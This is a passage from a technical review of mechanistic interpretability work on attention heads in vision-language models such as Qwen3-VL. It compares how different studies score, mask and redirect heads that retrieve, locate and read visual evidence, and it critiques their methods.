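These heads also matter for tasks other than grounding. Park and colleagues masked the 20 heads they had found on RefCOCO and tested the models on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B and the range of drops in score across all four main models.

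| Benchmark | Subject | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Loss in the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | Attributes | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 | 18–26 |
| Spatial457 | Single objects | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 | 27–41 |
| SpatialRGPT | Object size | 50.8 | 46.2 | 22.9 | 9–28 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial reasoning | 87.6 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 12–22 |
| MMStar | General visual questions | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.7 | 10–20 |
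| CountBenchQA | Counting | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 13–22 |
| MathVista | Visual mathematics | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 | 10–24 |

This is good evidence that the heads do more than help write coordinates, because the researchers chose them on one task and tested them on others. The losses are much smaller than in grounding, though. Some questions don't require the model to locate a particular object, and on multiple-choice questions a model that cannot find the object will sometimes guess correctly. Other heads may also provide enough information to name a colour but not to place a box.

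The masking removes a head's output at every position, so these results don't show whether the information takes the direct or the text-mediated route. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their score measures where a head gets information, but not what information it extracts. Locating the right region and writing out its content can be separate functions, as the distinction between pointer and writer heads suggests.

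### Finding evidence in a long context

Li and colleagues looked for similar heads in much longer inputs, where the evidence may be one sentence or picture among tens of thousands of tokens. They measured attention from the question instead of the output. This approach comes from text models, where Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, used it to find retrieval heads from a handful of realistic examples rather than from copying in needle tests. If $q$ is the set of question tokens and $G_x$ the set of evidence tokens in example $x$, a head's score is

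$$S_h(x)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\ \sum_{j\in G_x}A^h_{t,j}.$$

In Park and colleagues' terms, this combines question tokens, the sum and the average.

A head can score well without responding to the question at all, for example if a sink happens to lie in the evidence. Li and colleagues correct for this with null-question calibration. They run the model again on the same context with "N/A" in place of the question, giving the input $x_\varnothing$, and subtract the second score from the first:

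$$S_h^{\text{cal}}(x)=S_h(x)-S_h(x_\varnothing).$$

Suppose one head puts 0.30 of its attention on the evidence with the real question and 0.25 with "N/A", while another puts 0.12 and 0.01 there. The first head has the higher raw score, but subtracting the "N/A" score leaves it with 0.05 and the second with 0.11, so the second ranks higher after calibration. The wording of the null question has little effect on which heads rank highest. With four alternatives, including a string of unrelated words, at least 57 of the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B stayed the same.

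Calibration could also hide some useful heads. A head might attend to a planted sentence about a lighthouse because the sentence stands out from the web pages around it, and still pass its content on. Such a head would attend to the sentence under both questions, so it would score close to zero.

Li and colleagues scored heads on four tasks:

- *Text retrieval.* A short fact, such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse", is somewhere in a long mix of text and images.
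- *Rendered-text retrieval.* The same fact appears as a picture of the sentence.
- *Image retrieval.* A small picture appears inside a larger one, and the model has to match it to the correct option.
- *Identical-image retrieval.* A picture appears on its own, and the model has to say whether it is in the context.

They tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and 120 prompts for each combination of task and length. In Gemma 3, they scored only the layers in which tokens can attend to the whole context.

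Averaged over context lengths, between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score, depending on the model and task. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that multimodal retrieval heads are sparse, like retrieval heads in text models. The remaining heads account for the other half, so attention to the evidence is concentrated but not confined to a few heads. At least one of the underlying scores needs checking, because the highest score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on rendered text is 1.77, and a head's attention to the evidence cannot total more than 1. Overlapping evidence spans could explain this if some tokens were counted twice.

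### Masking with better controls

For the masking tests, Li and colleagues set all the attention weights of the top 5% of heads (58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B) to zero, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer. As a control, they also masked random heads from the same layers. Park and colleagues did not run this control. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on image retrieval.

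| Heads masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers | 22.8% |
| 58 image-retrieval heads | 0.0% |

Removing the retrieval heads lowers accuracy by 36 points more than removing random heads chosen without matching layers, but only 23 points more than removing random heads from the same layers. So a large part of the damage comes from removing that many heads from those layers, whichever heads they are. The retrieval heads still matter more than the layer-matched random heads, and the gap might be larger if accuracy could fall below zero.

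A score of exactly zero is strange for a multiple-choice task, so the masking may have damaged the model's ability to choose an option as well as its ability to find the picture.

In a more selective test, Li and colleagues left the 58 heads in place and blocked only their connections from the evidence to the question and the generated answer. Text retrieval fell from 100% to 20.6%, and image retrieval again fell from 55% to zero. Because the heads could still do everything else they normally do, the text result is strong evidence that they carry information from the evidence to later positions. Missing information alone still doesn't easily explain why image retrieval fell to zero.

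The effect also depends on how many heads are removed. On questions about long documents, the unmasked model scored 48.2%. Removing the top 1% of image-retrieval heads (about 12) lowered the score to 23.3%, removing 5% lowered it to 10.0%, and removing 10% lowered it to 3.3%. Repetitive outputs also became more common, rising from 1% of outputs with 1% of heads removed to 6% with 5% removed and 28% with 10% removed. Removing 1% is therefore the most informative test, because it halved the score with almost no repetitive outputs.

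Li and colleagues also masked the combined head sets from all four tasks. The score on long documents fell from 48.2% to 5.7%, and on questions about slides from 71.2% to 8.9%. Masking random heads reduced these scores to 32.2% and 52.6%. On four visual reasoning benchmarks, accuracy dropped by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it first wrote out its reasoning. The drop may be larger with written reasoning because the model has to keep returning to the image as it reasons. But Li and colleagues note that a longer answer also gives the masked model more chances to make a mistake.

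The attention of these heads is also useful for searching documents. When Li and colleagues ranked pages by how much attention the selected heads gave them, the correct page came first 64.7% of the time, averaged over types of document. The best published method they compared against reached 57.0%. Averaging the attention of all heads gave 61.8%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on selecting heads.

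### Different evidence, different heads

Some attention heads seem to retrieve both text and images, while others mainly retrieve one. Across the six models and five context lengths, the top text-retrieval and image-retrieval heads overlapped by 51% on average, with a range from 18% to 64%, whereas two random sets of this size would overlap by about 5%.

The overlap between text and rendered-text retrieval was much higher, at 79% on average. A picture of a sentence enters the model as image tokens, like a photograph, but the model finds it largely with the heads it uses for ordinary text. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the evidence matters more than its form. The comparison is biased towards this conclusion because the two tasks also share their questions. The score measures attention from the question's tokens, so the same words may activate the same heads whether the answer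 is in text or in a picture. A fairer test would be to ask identical questions about a photograph and a written description of it.

The set of heads also changes with context length. The table shows how many of the top heads at 8,000 tokens were still among the top heads at 128,000, averaged over the six models.

| Task | Heads retained |
|---|---|
| Rendered-text retrieval | 76% |
| Text retrieval | 71% |
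| Identical-image retrieval | 70% |
| Image retrieval | 60% |

Identical images behave more like text here than like pictures hidden inside larger pictures, perhaps because a whole picture is easier to pick out, whatever surrounds it. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the average layer was 33 for image-retrieval heads that appeared only in short contexts and 52 for those that appeared only in long contexts. Li and colleagues suggest that the model must do more processing before it can find evidence in a long context.

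Part of the change is noise from the choice of examples. Even at the same context length, two separate samples of 20 examples shared only 85% of the top image-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 95% for each of the other tasks. Most of the disagreement came from heads close to the 5% cutoff.

Heads found at one context length remain important at others. Masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced image retrieval to zero and text retrieval to 9.1% in contexts of over 100,000 tokens. Masking those found at 128,000 tokens reduced both to zero in contexts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens. The heads that change with context length may matter less than the ones that stay the same.

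The context around the evidence also affects which heads retrieve it. Li and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and raised the share of images in the context from none to 40%, counting each image and each block of about 500 text tokens as one unit. The top text-retrieval heads still overlapped by 87% with those from an all-text context, but the top image-retrieval heads overlapped by only 72%. The other images probably make the relevant image harder to find, so the model may need additional heads to distinguish it from them.

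### Heads for pages of text

Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, studied a case between text and pictures. They turned long passages into images of pages, so they knew exactly where the supporting sentences were. Their score adds up a head's attention to the image tokens and gives each token a weight $w_j$, the share of its patch that the evidence covers. It then divides the total by $\rho$, the share of the whole image that the evidence occupies:

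$$\bar R_h=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_j w_j A^h_j .$$

If the evidence covers 2% of the page and a head gives it 30% of its attention, the score is 15. Dividing by the size of the evidence keeps long passages from giving every head a high score. Pei and colleagues call a head a Visual Evidence Retrieval Head if its score is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B, fewer than 1.65% of heads qualified.

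They measured attention at the first output token in ordinary models. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, attention at the first token was unreliable, so they used the first token at which the model's prediction of the next token was noticeably uncertain. They argue that this is when the model looks for evidence, but they base this mainly on a qualitative look at examples.

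Masking had a much smaller effect here than in the results above. Pei and colleagues masked only five heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Dataset | No masking | Random heads | OCR heads | Evidence heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocMath | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Qasper | 28.4 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| HotpotQA | 28.5 | 26.6 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
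| MuSiQue | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

The average loss is 4.1 points for the evidence heads, 0.7 for random heads and 0.5 for OCR heads, which earlier work had linked to recognising text in images. Over half of the total loss comes from Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers. On DocMath and MuSiQue, the model's scores were already so low that they could not fall much. The results support the idea that the evidence heads help find passages, but the claim that they are critical for reasoning over long documents rests mostly on two datasets.

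To help the model, Pei and colleagues then took the 20 patches that the top five heads attended to most, looked up the lines of text at the same height on the page, and added those lines to the prompt. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's combined score by 21.3%, while adding random lines raised it by only 1.1%. The heads therefore point to useful passages. But the added lines came from the original text, not from the model's own reading of the page, so the gain also includes the benefit of a perfect transcript.

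### Question tokens or output tokens?

The studies disagree about which tokens to measure attention from. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that scoring heads by attention from the question tokens works better for text models, and Li and colleagues use the same approach. Park and colleagues find that output tokens work better for grounding. The next table compares the methods.

| Heads | Attention measured from | What raises a head's score |
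|---|---|---|
| Visual heads | Answer token | Attention to any image token, especially if concentrated |
| Localization heads | Last word piece of the description | Compact clusters of attention |
| Visual Retrieval Heads | All output tokens | Attention to the object's box |
| Multimodal retrieval heads | Question tokens | More attention to the evidence than with a null question |
| Visual Evidence Retrieval Heads | First output token, or first uncertain one | Attention to the evidence, relative to its size |

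Park and colleagues class localization heads as an input-token method and Pei and colleagues' heads as an output-token method, but the two methods may measure attention at positions only a few tokens apart. A model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position of the prompt, so attention at the "first output token" can come from a position that is still part of the input.

Park and colleagues' own results are also mixed. They masked the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads in four models, choosing the heads by scoring them from either output tokens or question tokens. Scoring from output tokens identified the more important heads in 12 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. With 10 heads masked, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 33.4% when the heads were chosen from output tokens and 80.5% when they were chosen from question tokens. Scoring from question tokens did better in the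 other four comparisons. For example, masking the top five heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B left accuracy at 56.1% with question tokens and 79.3% with output tokens. Using both kinds of token together worked about as well as output tokens alone in three models and less well in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. In grounding, the answer is a location, and the model needs it again for each coordinate. In a long document, the model first has to find one relevant item among many distractors, and it can do this while it processes the question. In support of this account, Li and colleagues found that masking the heads only while the model wrote its answer hurt performance far less than masking them during the prompt as well, so some of the retrieval must happen before the answer begins.

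The two routes for image information suggest a similar explanation. Heads on the text-mediated route should score highly from question tokens, and heads on the direct route from output tokens. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B uses different routes for naming a shape and for comparing the positions of two objects. If the explanation is right, the better tokens to score from should also differ between these tasks. A small extension of their experiments could test this.

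For now, neither option is better in general. Li and colleagues' masking results show that scoring from the question finds important heads in long contexts, but not that it finds the most important ones. Park and colleagues compared the two options directly, but only for grounding. A researcher who wants to know which heads matter for a new task should probably score from both places and use masking to choose between the results.

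### Do the heads come from the language model?

Developers usually build a vision-language model from an existing language model, so its retrieval heads could have existed before it was able to take images. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it is based on. They scored heads in both models on 128 questions with written evidence. Of the top 58 text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also in the top group in Qwen3-8B, compared with about three expected by chance. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B shared 34 of their top 39 heads, though that comparison concerns instruction tuning, not the addition of images.

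Park and colleagues compared vision-language models that share a language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both use Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both use Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair differ in their image encoder, connector and later training. But their lists of the top 20 heads on RefCOCO share 15 entries in the first pair and 18 in the second, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

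The heads are also interchangeable in masking tests. Park and colleagues found the top 20 heads in one model and masked the heads at the same places in its partner. They report large drops for all three pairs they tried, close to those from masking a model's own heads. For the pair based on Llama 3, the results on RefCOCO were:

| Heads masked | Magma-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 85.8% |
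| Random heads | 64.0% | 77.8% |
| The model's own top 20 | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| The other model's top 20 | 0.0% | 5.8% |

Bi and colleagues had earlier seen a sign of this in LLaVA-type models, where head scores correlated above 0.8 within a model family but below 0.1 between families. The low correlation between families means little, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Head 12 in a Llama model has no special connection with head 12 in a Phi model, even if both models contain heads that do the same job.

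Different methods also sometimes find the same heads. Pei and colleagues single out two heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that scored highly on every dataset of rendered pages. Only one of them, head 11 in layer 21, is also among Park and colleagues' top 20 for objects in photographs, assuming both papers number heads the same way.

These results make it likely that the language model determines which heads find visual evidence, but they don't show that the heads could already find it before training on images. The comparison with Qwen3-8B covers only text retrieval, because that model cannot take images as input. Li and colleagues also found that only about half of the top image-retrieval heads are top text-retrieval heads, so the persistence of text-retrieval heads is little evidence about the other half.

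The transfer between partner models could also arise from their training on images, since both start from the same weights. A head in Qwen3-8B might track something unrelated to retrieval, such as which noun an adjective belongs to, but have weights that are easy to adapt to finding objects. Training could then turn it into an image-retrieval head in both models independently. The lists would match and the masking would transfer, even though neither model had inherited the ability.

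Training can change how strongly such heads respond. After Pei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 45,000 questions about pages of text, the average score of the top 5% of heads was about 25% higher on the same kind of question and about 90% higher on DocMath.

To test whether these heads were inherited from the text model or adapted later, one could freeze the language model and train only the connector. If the same heads then attended to the object the question refers to, and masking them ruined grounding, the ability to find visual evidence must already have been in the text model's weights. If different heads located the object, or the model could not locate objects at all, training on images must have created much of the ability. A simpler first step would be to examine what the heads that Qwen3-VL-8B uses only for images do in Qwen3-8B.

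## Do the heads that look at an image copy what they see?

Some attention heads carry image content to text positions, and the model's answer depends on a fraction of them. Heads may also copy, meaning that they promote the word for what an image patch shows. The evidence for copying is strongest for text inside a picture and weaker for objects and colours.

Attention weights show that a head attends to a patch, but only tests of its output can show whether it carries or copies what the patch contains.

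### Pointing at a picture and passing it on

*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* compares where heads attend with what they output, in two sizes each of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Each of the four models has 1,152 heads in 36 layers. In the paper's test, ICIR-MCQ, the prompt contains five or six photographs between unrelated passages of text. The model must choose which of four captions best describes one of the photographs, such as the one that contains a zebra. Only one photograph contains a zebra, but all four captions mention zebras, so the model has to find the right photograph and check its details.

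The researchers measured every head at the last mention of "zebra" in the prompt, position $p$. The pointer score of picture $i$ is the head's total attention to that picture's tokens, $\mathcal{I}_i$:

$$s_i^{\text{pointer}}=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}_i}A_{p,j}.$$

A head is right if the zebra picture gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 18% of the time, and the median head does little better, at about 20%. In all four models, the best head is head 10 in layer 21, which is right 87% to 92% of the time.

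This head also works on Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as whether there is a bottle in the image that contains a sofa. With ten photographs in the prompt, the head attends most to the right one in 79% to 84% of cases. CLIP, which scores each photograph separately against the name of the object, finds the right one in 57%. The models answer only 66% to 68% of these yes/no questions correctly, so the head often picks out the right picture when the answer is wrong. After finding the picture, the model must still determine whether it contains a bottle.

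For the writer score, the researchers trained a small retriever on each head's output $o_p$. It has one linear layer $F$ for the output and another, $G$, for the average $\bar v_i$ of a picture's image tokens, and it compares the results by cosine similarity:

$$s_i^{\text{writer}}=\cos\left(F o_p,\;G\bar v_i\right).$$

The retriever has to pick the right picture from 1,200 that were not in its training data. It succeeds 47% to 60% of the time with the best head in each model and 8% to 10% with the median head.

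The median is well above the chance level, which is below 0.1%, but it may have little to do with the picture. The position holds the word "zebra", so a head could pass on that word alone, and the retriever could then guess among the zebra pictures in the pool. Given how many pictures share a category, this would succeed roughly 6% to 9% of the time. But the top heads carry more than the word. When the researchers trained retrievers on the region around the object and allowed only candidates of the same category, the retrievers for the top 100 heads picked the right region in 42% to 48% of cases.

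Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by pointer score are also in the top 100 by writer score, compared with about nine expected by chance. Both groups concentrate in the middle of the model, with layers 18 to 27 containing 71 to 82 of the top pointer heads and 47 to 60 of the top writer heads. Even among heads that point equally well, attention predicts output poorly. Among heads that attend most to the right picture 30% to 40% of the time, the writer score at the 90th percentile is about four times the score at the 10th.

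### Which of these heads does the answer depend on?

A trained retriever can pick up information that no later layer uses, so the researchers also measured accuracy on Visual Haystacks after removing selected heads. They zeroed each head's output from the words that identify the picture to the end of the prompt. They removed heads that rank highly on both scores, only on the pointer score, or only on the writer score. The table shows results for a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with two pictures in the prompt. Each figure is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing the same number of random heads. With no heads removed, the model answered 76.1% correctly.

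| Heads removed | High on both scores | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 10 | −18.0 | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |

In the four main models, too, removing heads that are high on both scores had the largest effect on average, once the researchers removed at least ten. InternVL3.5-8B is a partial exception, because with five or more pictures and at least 25 heads removed, removing the pointer-only heads had an equal or larger effect.

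The writer-only heads' outputs contain information from the image that apparently isn't needed for the answers. When the researchers rebuilt these outputs from the right picture's tokens alone, the retriever did about as well as with the full outputs. Yet removing the heads hardly changed the answers.

The comparison between the other two groups is harder to interpret. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* concludes that the heads that both point and write are the ones that matter, but these include five to eight of the top ten pointer heads in each main model, and the researchers removed the strongest pointers first. Their larger effect may therefore come from better pointing. Comparing heads with equal pointer scores but different writer scores would separate the two explanations.

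The writer score may also measure the wrong content. It is high when a head's output identifies one picture among 1,200, but the question is only about a bottle. A head that passed on information about the bottle alone could be essential and still score low. This could be why removing pointer-only heads lowered LLaVA-OneVision's performance by up to 13 points.

### Redirecting heads to another region

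Removing a head can make an answer wrong for many reasons. A more specific test is to leave the head in place, change where it attends, and predict what the model will describe instead. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with comic strips of six panels in a row. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and scored every head by its attention to the panel in question:

$$\text{gaze score}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k},$$

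where $A_{k,j}$ is the attention from the last position to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. They call the top 100 heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28, which overlaps the band of the pointer heads. When the model describes the whole strip without being asked about a particular panel, the attention of these heads moves from panel to panel along with the text.

Other searches have found heads with similar attention. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes "feature retrieval heads", selected by their causal effect, that attend mainly to the patches of the object the model is describing. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also finds that heads in the middle and late layers are crucial when a model names the main object, and that a few of the same heads are involved across different pictures.

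To redirect the gaze heads, Gandikota and Bau added a large number to the heads' attention scores for one target panel and subtracted it from their scores for the other five. They then asked the vision-language model what the main event in the strip was, and used another language model, Claude Sonnet, to judge which panel the answer fitted best. The answer best fitted the target panel in 83.1% of 3,000 cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Making the same change to 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, and making it to every head destroyed the output.

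Redirection also works partway through a description. The researchers switched the target panel every 50 tokens, and the model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3" while their content followed the new targets. A judge that was not given the schedule matched 71% of the segments to the intended panel, compared with 16% for the control heads. In ordinary photographs from COCO, redirecting the heads to an object's box made the model name that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the control heads.

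Removing the gaze heads could make the model fail a question about panel 4 just by damaging it, but damage alone wouldn't make it describe panel 4 correctly when the question was about the whole strip. The gaze heads are therefore enough to determine which region the model describes, provided that the rest of the model is working.

The intervention is strong, however, and it also takes attention from text, although Gandikota and Bau say that it leaves attention to text untouched. They don't edit the scores for text tokens, but a head's weights have to sum to one, so raising one panel's scores lowers the weight on everything else. Suppose a head gives 0.94 of its attention to text, 0.05 to other panels and 0.01 to the target. Adding 10 to the target's scores multiplies its relative weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which gives the target more than 99% of the attention. A head that hardly used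 the panel now writes the panel's content at full strength. With a change of 1, which multiplies the relative weight by only 2.7, the answer fitted the chosen panel in 33.2% of cases. The high figure for a change of 10 shows what these heads can do when they are forced to attend to a panel. The evidence that they normally do it is that their attention follows the description.

The control result also depends on which heads are chosen. When the researchers drew control heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking, instead of from layers 20 to 35, redirection succeeded in 38.6% of cases. The judging rule also lowers the control figures, because an answer nearly identical to the original counts as a miss whichever panel it fits. Gaze heads still redirect the answer much more often than other heads, but other heads can steer it to some extent.

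For each model, the next table uses the number of heads that worked best on the test strips, so the figures for gaze heads are slightly optimistic.

| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
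| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The three weakest models were trained with a frozen image encoder, which Gandikota and Bau suggest as a possible cause. They stress that this is a hypothesis, since the models also differ in other ways.

None of this shows that gaze heads copy, because three different mechanisms would change the description in the same way. A redirected head might write "treasure map" itself, pass on visual features that later layers turn into words, or pass on only the location, which would lead other heads to read the panel.

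### Heads that read text in images

Reading text in images is the closest visual case to literal copying, because the experimenter doesn't have to choose a word to stand for the patch. If a picture shows 7294 and the model writes "7294", the output repeats what the image tokens represent.

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, adapted the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues to images. They hid a number or a sentence in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images and asked the model for the hidden part. Their OCR (optical character recognition) score is again the share of the answer's word pieces for which a head earns credit. To earn it, the position the head attends to most now has to be a patch that shows part of the answer, instead of a matching word piece. A head counts as an OCR head if its score averages above 0.1 over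 1,200 examples and exceeds 0.1 in at least a tenth of them.

The score is lenient in one respect, because it counts attention to any patch of the answer. A head that attends to the "7" while the model writes all four digits gets the full score, although it could have supplied only one of them.

The researchers masked the top 20 heads of each kind in two models. DocVQA and MP-DocVQA contain questions about scanned documents, while NQ and HotpotQA provide the evidence as ordinary text. The scores are F1.

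| Model | Dataset | No masking | OCR heads | Text-retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | DocVQA | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| | MP-DocVQA | 69.1 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| | NQ | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| | HotpotQA | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | DocVQA | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| | MP-DocVQA | 35.0 | 20.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
| | NQ | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
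| | HotpotQA | 35.8 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

Masking OCR heads mainly lowers scores on questions about documents, and masking text-retrieval heads mainly lowers scores on questions about text. A drop on only one task would be weaker evidence that the two groups do different things, because one group could simply be more important for every task. The exceptions are InternVL2-8B on NQ, where masking either group has little effect, and Qwen2-VL-7B on documents, where masking the text-retrieval heads also lowers scores by 7 to 9 points.

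Baek and colleagues conclude that OCR heads and text-retrieval heads are clearly distinct groups. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, and found 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. But the index is low whenever one group is much larger than the other, and they found on average 91% more OCR heads than text-retrieval heads. If that ratio holds for both models, about three quarters of the text-retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B are also OCR heads, compared with about a third in InternVL2-8B. That would explain why masking text-retrieval heads hurts performance on document questions only in Qwen2-VL.

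They also propose that OCR heads respond to the shapes of characters, because "1" and "i" share four of their five highest-scoring heads and "9", "g" and "q" share three. However, two of the shared heads appear in both groups, so some heads may score highly for every character. The proposal needs a comparison with characters that look nothing alike.

### One group of heads for typed and printed text?

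*From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite conclusion about overlap. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas. Their score is stricter because a head gets credit only when the position it attends to most is a patch showing the characters the model is writing at that moment.

In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 of the top 20 heads for transcribing text are also among the top 20 for retrieving a typed sentence from a long context. The overlap is 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlaps for text, tables and formulas are 15, 15 and 13. Chance would produce an overlap of about one. The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest, because by the calculation above the overlap was already high in the Qwen2-VL model that Baek and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also found that models retrieve rendered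 text largely with the heads they use for typed text.

Removing heads provides evidence that retrieving text and transcribing images depend on some of the same heads, most clearly in Qwen2-VL-2B. Removing that model's top 20 text-retrieval heads raised the share of characters it got wrong when transcribing a page from 0.11 to 0.62. Removing its top 20 heads for transcribing text lowered its recall of a typed sentence from 0.91 to 0.36. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing 20 transcription heads left recall unchanged. Removing 27 lowered it from 1.00 to 0.97 when the heads had been identified on running text, to 0.41 when identified on tables, and to 0.34 when identified on formulas.

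The overlap is weaker for choosing between photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best pointer head ranks only 118th at finding a typed number, and the best head for finding the number ranks 137th at pointing at pictures. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* treats this comparison as only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in several other ways.

The shared heads also aren't important for every visual task. When Huangfu and colleagues removed them from Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy on POPE's questions about objects fell by at most 0.56 points, which was not significantly more than when they removed random heads from the same layers.

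### Swapping a 3 for an 8

Attention and removal still leave open whether a head passes on the character itself. Huangfu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL-2B with pairs of pictures that differ in a single character, for example "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". Let $x_s$ be the vectors from the run on the 3, $x'_s$ those from the run on the 8, and $G$ the positions of the patches that cover the digit. At the step where the model is about to write the digit, they replaced each selected head's output with

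$$\tilde o_t=\sum_{s\notin G}A_{t,s}W_OW_Vx_s+\sum_{s\in G}A_{t,s}W_OW_Vx'_s .$$

The attention weights $A_{t,s}$ all come from the run on the 3, so the head attends to the same positions in the same proportions, and only the content at the digit changes. The researchers did this for the 13 to 17 heads, depending on the task, that both transcribe and retrieve. They measured how far the logit of the new character rose relative to that of the old one.

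| Task | Pairs | Selected heads | Random heads from the same layers | Selected heads, patches elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 184 | 4.48 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Tables | 105 | 2.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Formulas | 128 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Every pair shifted towards the new character, in both directions of the swap. Since the attention was fixed, the shift must come from what the heads pass on. This is strong evidence that the heads carry the character's identity and that the model's prediction responds to it.

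The last column adds little, because swapping the vectors at other patches could hardly have had an effect. The two pictures are identical outside the digit, so those vectors are probably almost the same in both runs. The selected heads also tend to attend to the digit, which leaves little weight on other patches.

The model still wrote the old character in every case. In one example, the logit of "8" minus that of "3" rose from −11.9 to −6.8, less than halfway to a tie. The heads outside the selected group still read a 3, as did the selected heads at earlier positions. Huangfu and colleagues conclude that the selected heads alone are not sufficient to produce the copied character.

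This result also doesn't show that the heads copy in the strict sense. The later layers ran as usual after the swap, so the shift in the logits includes everything they did with the new output. The heads may promote "8" themselves, or they may pass on the shape of an 8, which later layers convert into the digit.

### From an image token to a word

A strict test has to isolate what a head's output-value circuit does with one image token. Leaving out normalisation, the direct contribution of image position $s$ to the logit of word $w$ through head $h$ is

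$$c_{h,s}(w)=A_{t,s}\,E_w W_OW_Vx_s ,$$

where $E_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $w$. If the head copies, this contribution should favour the word that describes the patch, and the favoured word should change when the patch does.

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) made this kind of measurement on LLaVA, using questions such as "What is the color of the dog?" The paper took the weighted value-output vectors from the image positions that hold the colour and projected them onto the vocabulary. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.719 for the correct colour and 0.017 for a random one. So for simple colour questions, the value-output matrices in the deep layers seem to turn image tokens into the right word.

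This result comes from one early model, and the comparison with a random colour is weak. Dogs are often brown or black, so a head that always promoted common dog colours would also beat a random colour. Showing the same dog in a different colour would rule that out. The projection also shows only what the vectors would promote directly, not how much the final answer depends on them.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) extends the idea beyond colour, reporting that in four vision-language models the heads that read text can also put into words the general meaning of image tokens that contain no text. The same heads would then turn both a printed "bus" and a photographed bus into words, which is close to copying from a picture. They would also be a visual counterpart to the concept-level heads that help translate a word between languages.

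Although heads can be used in this way, the model may not use them like this when it answers a question about a photograph. The POPE result of Huangfu and colleagues is a reason for caution. The two findings are compatible, though, because POPE asks for "yes" or "no", so a model could answer without producing the object's name. Removing the same heads while a model names or describes objects would be more informative.

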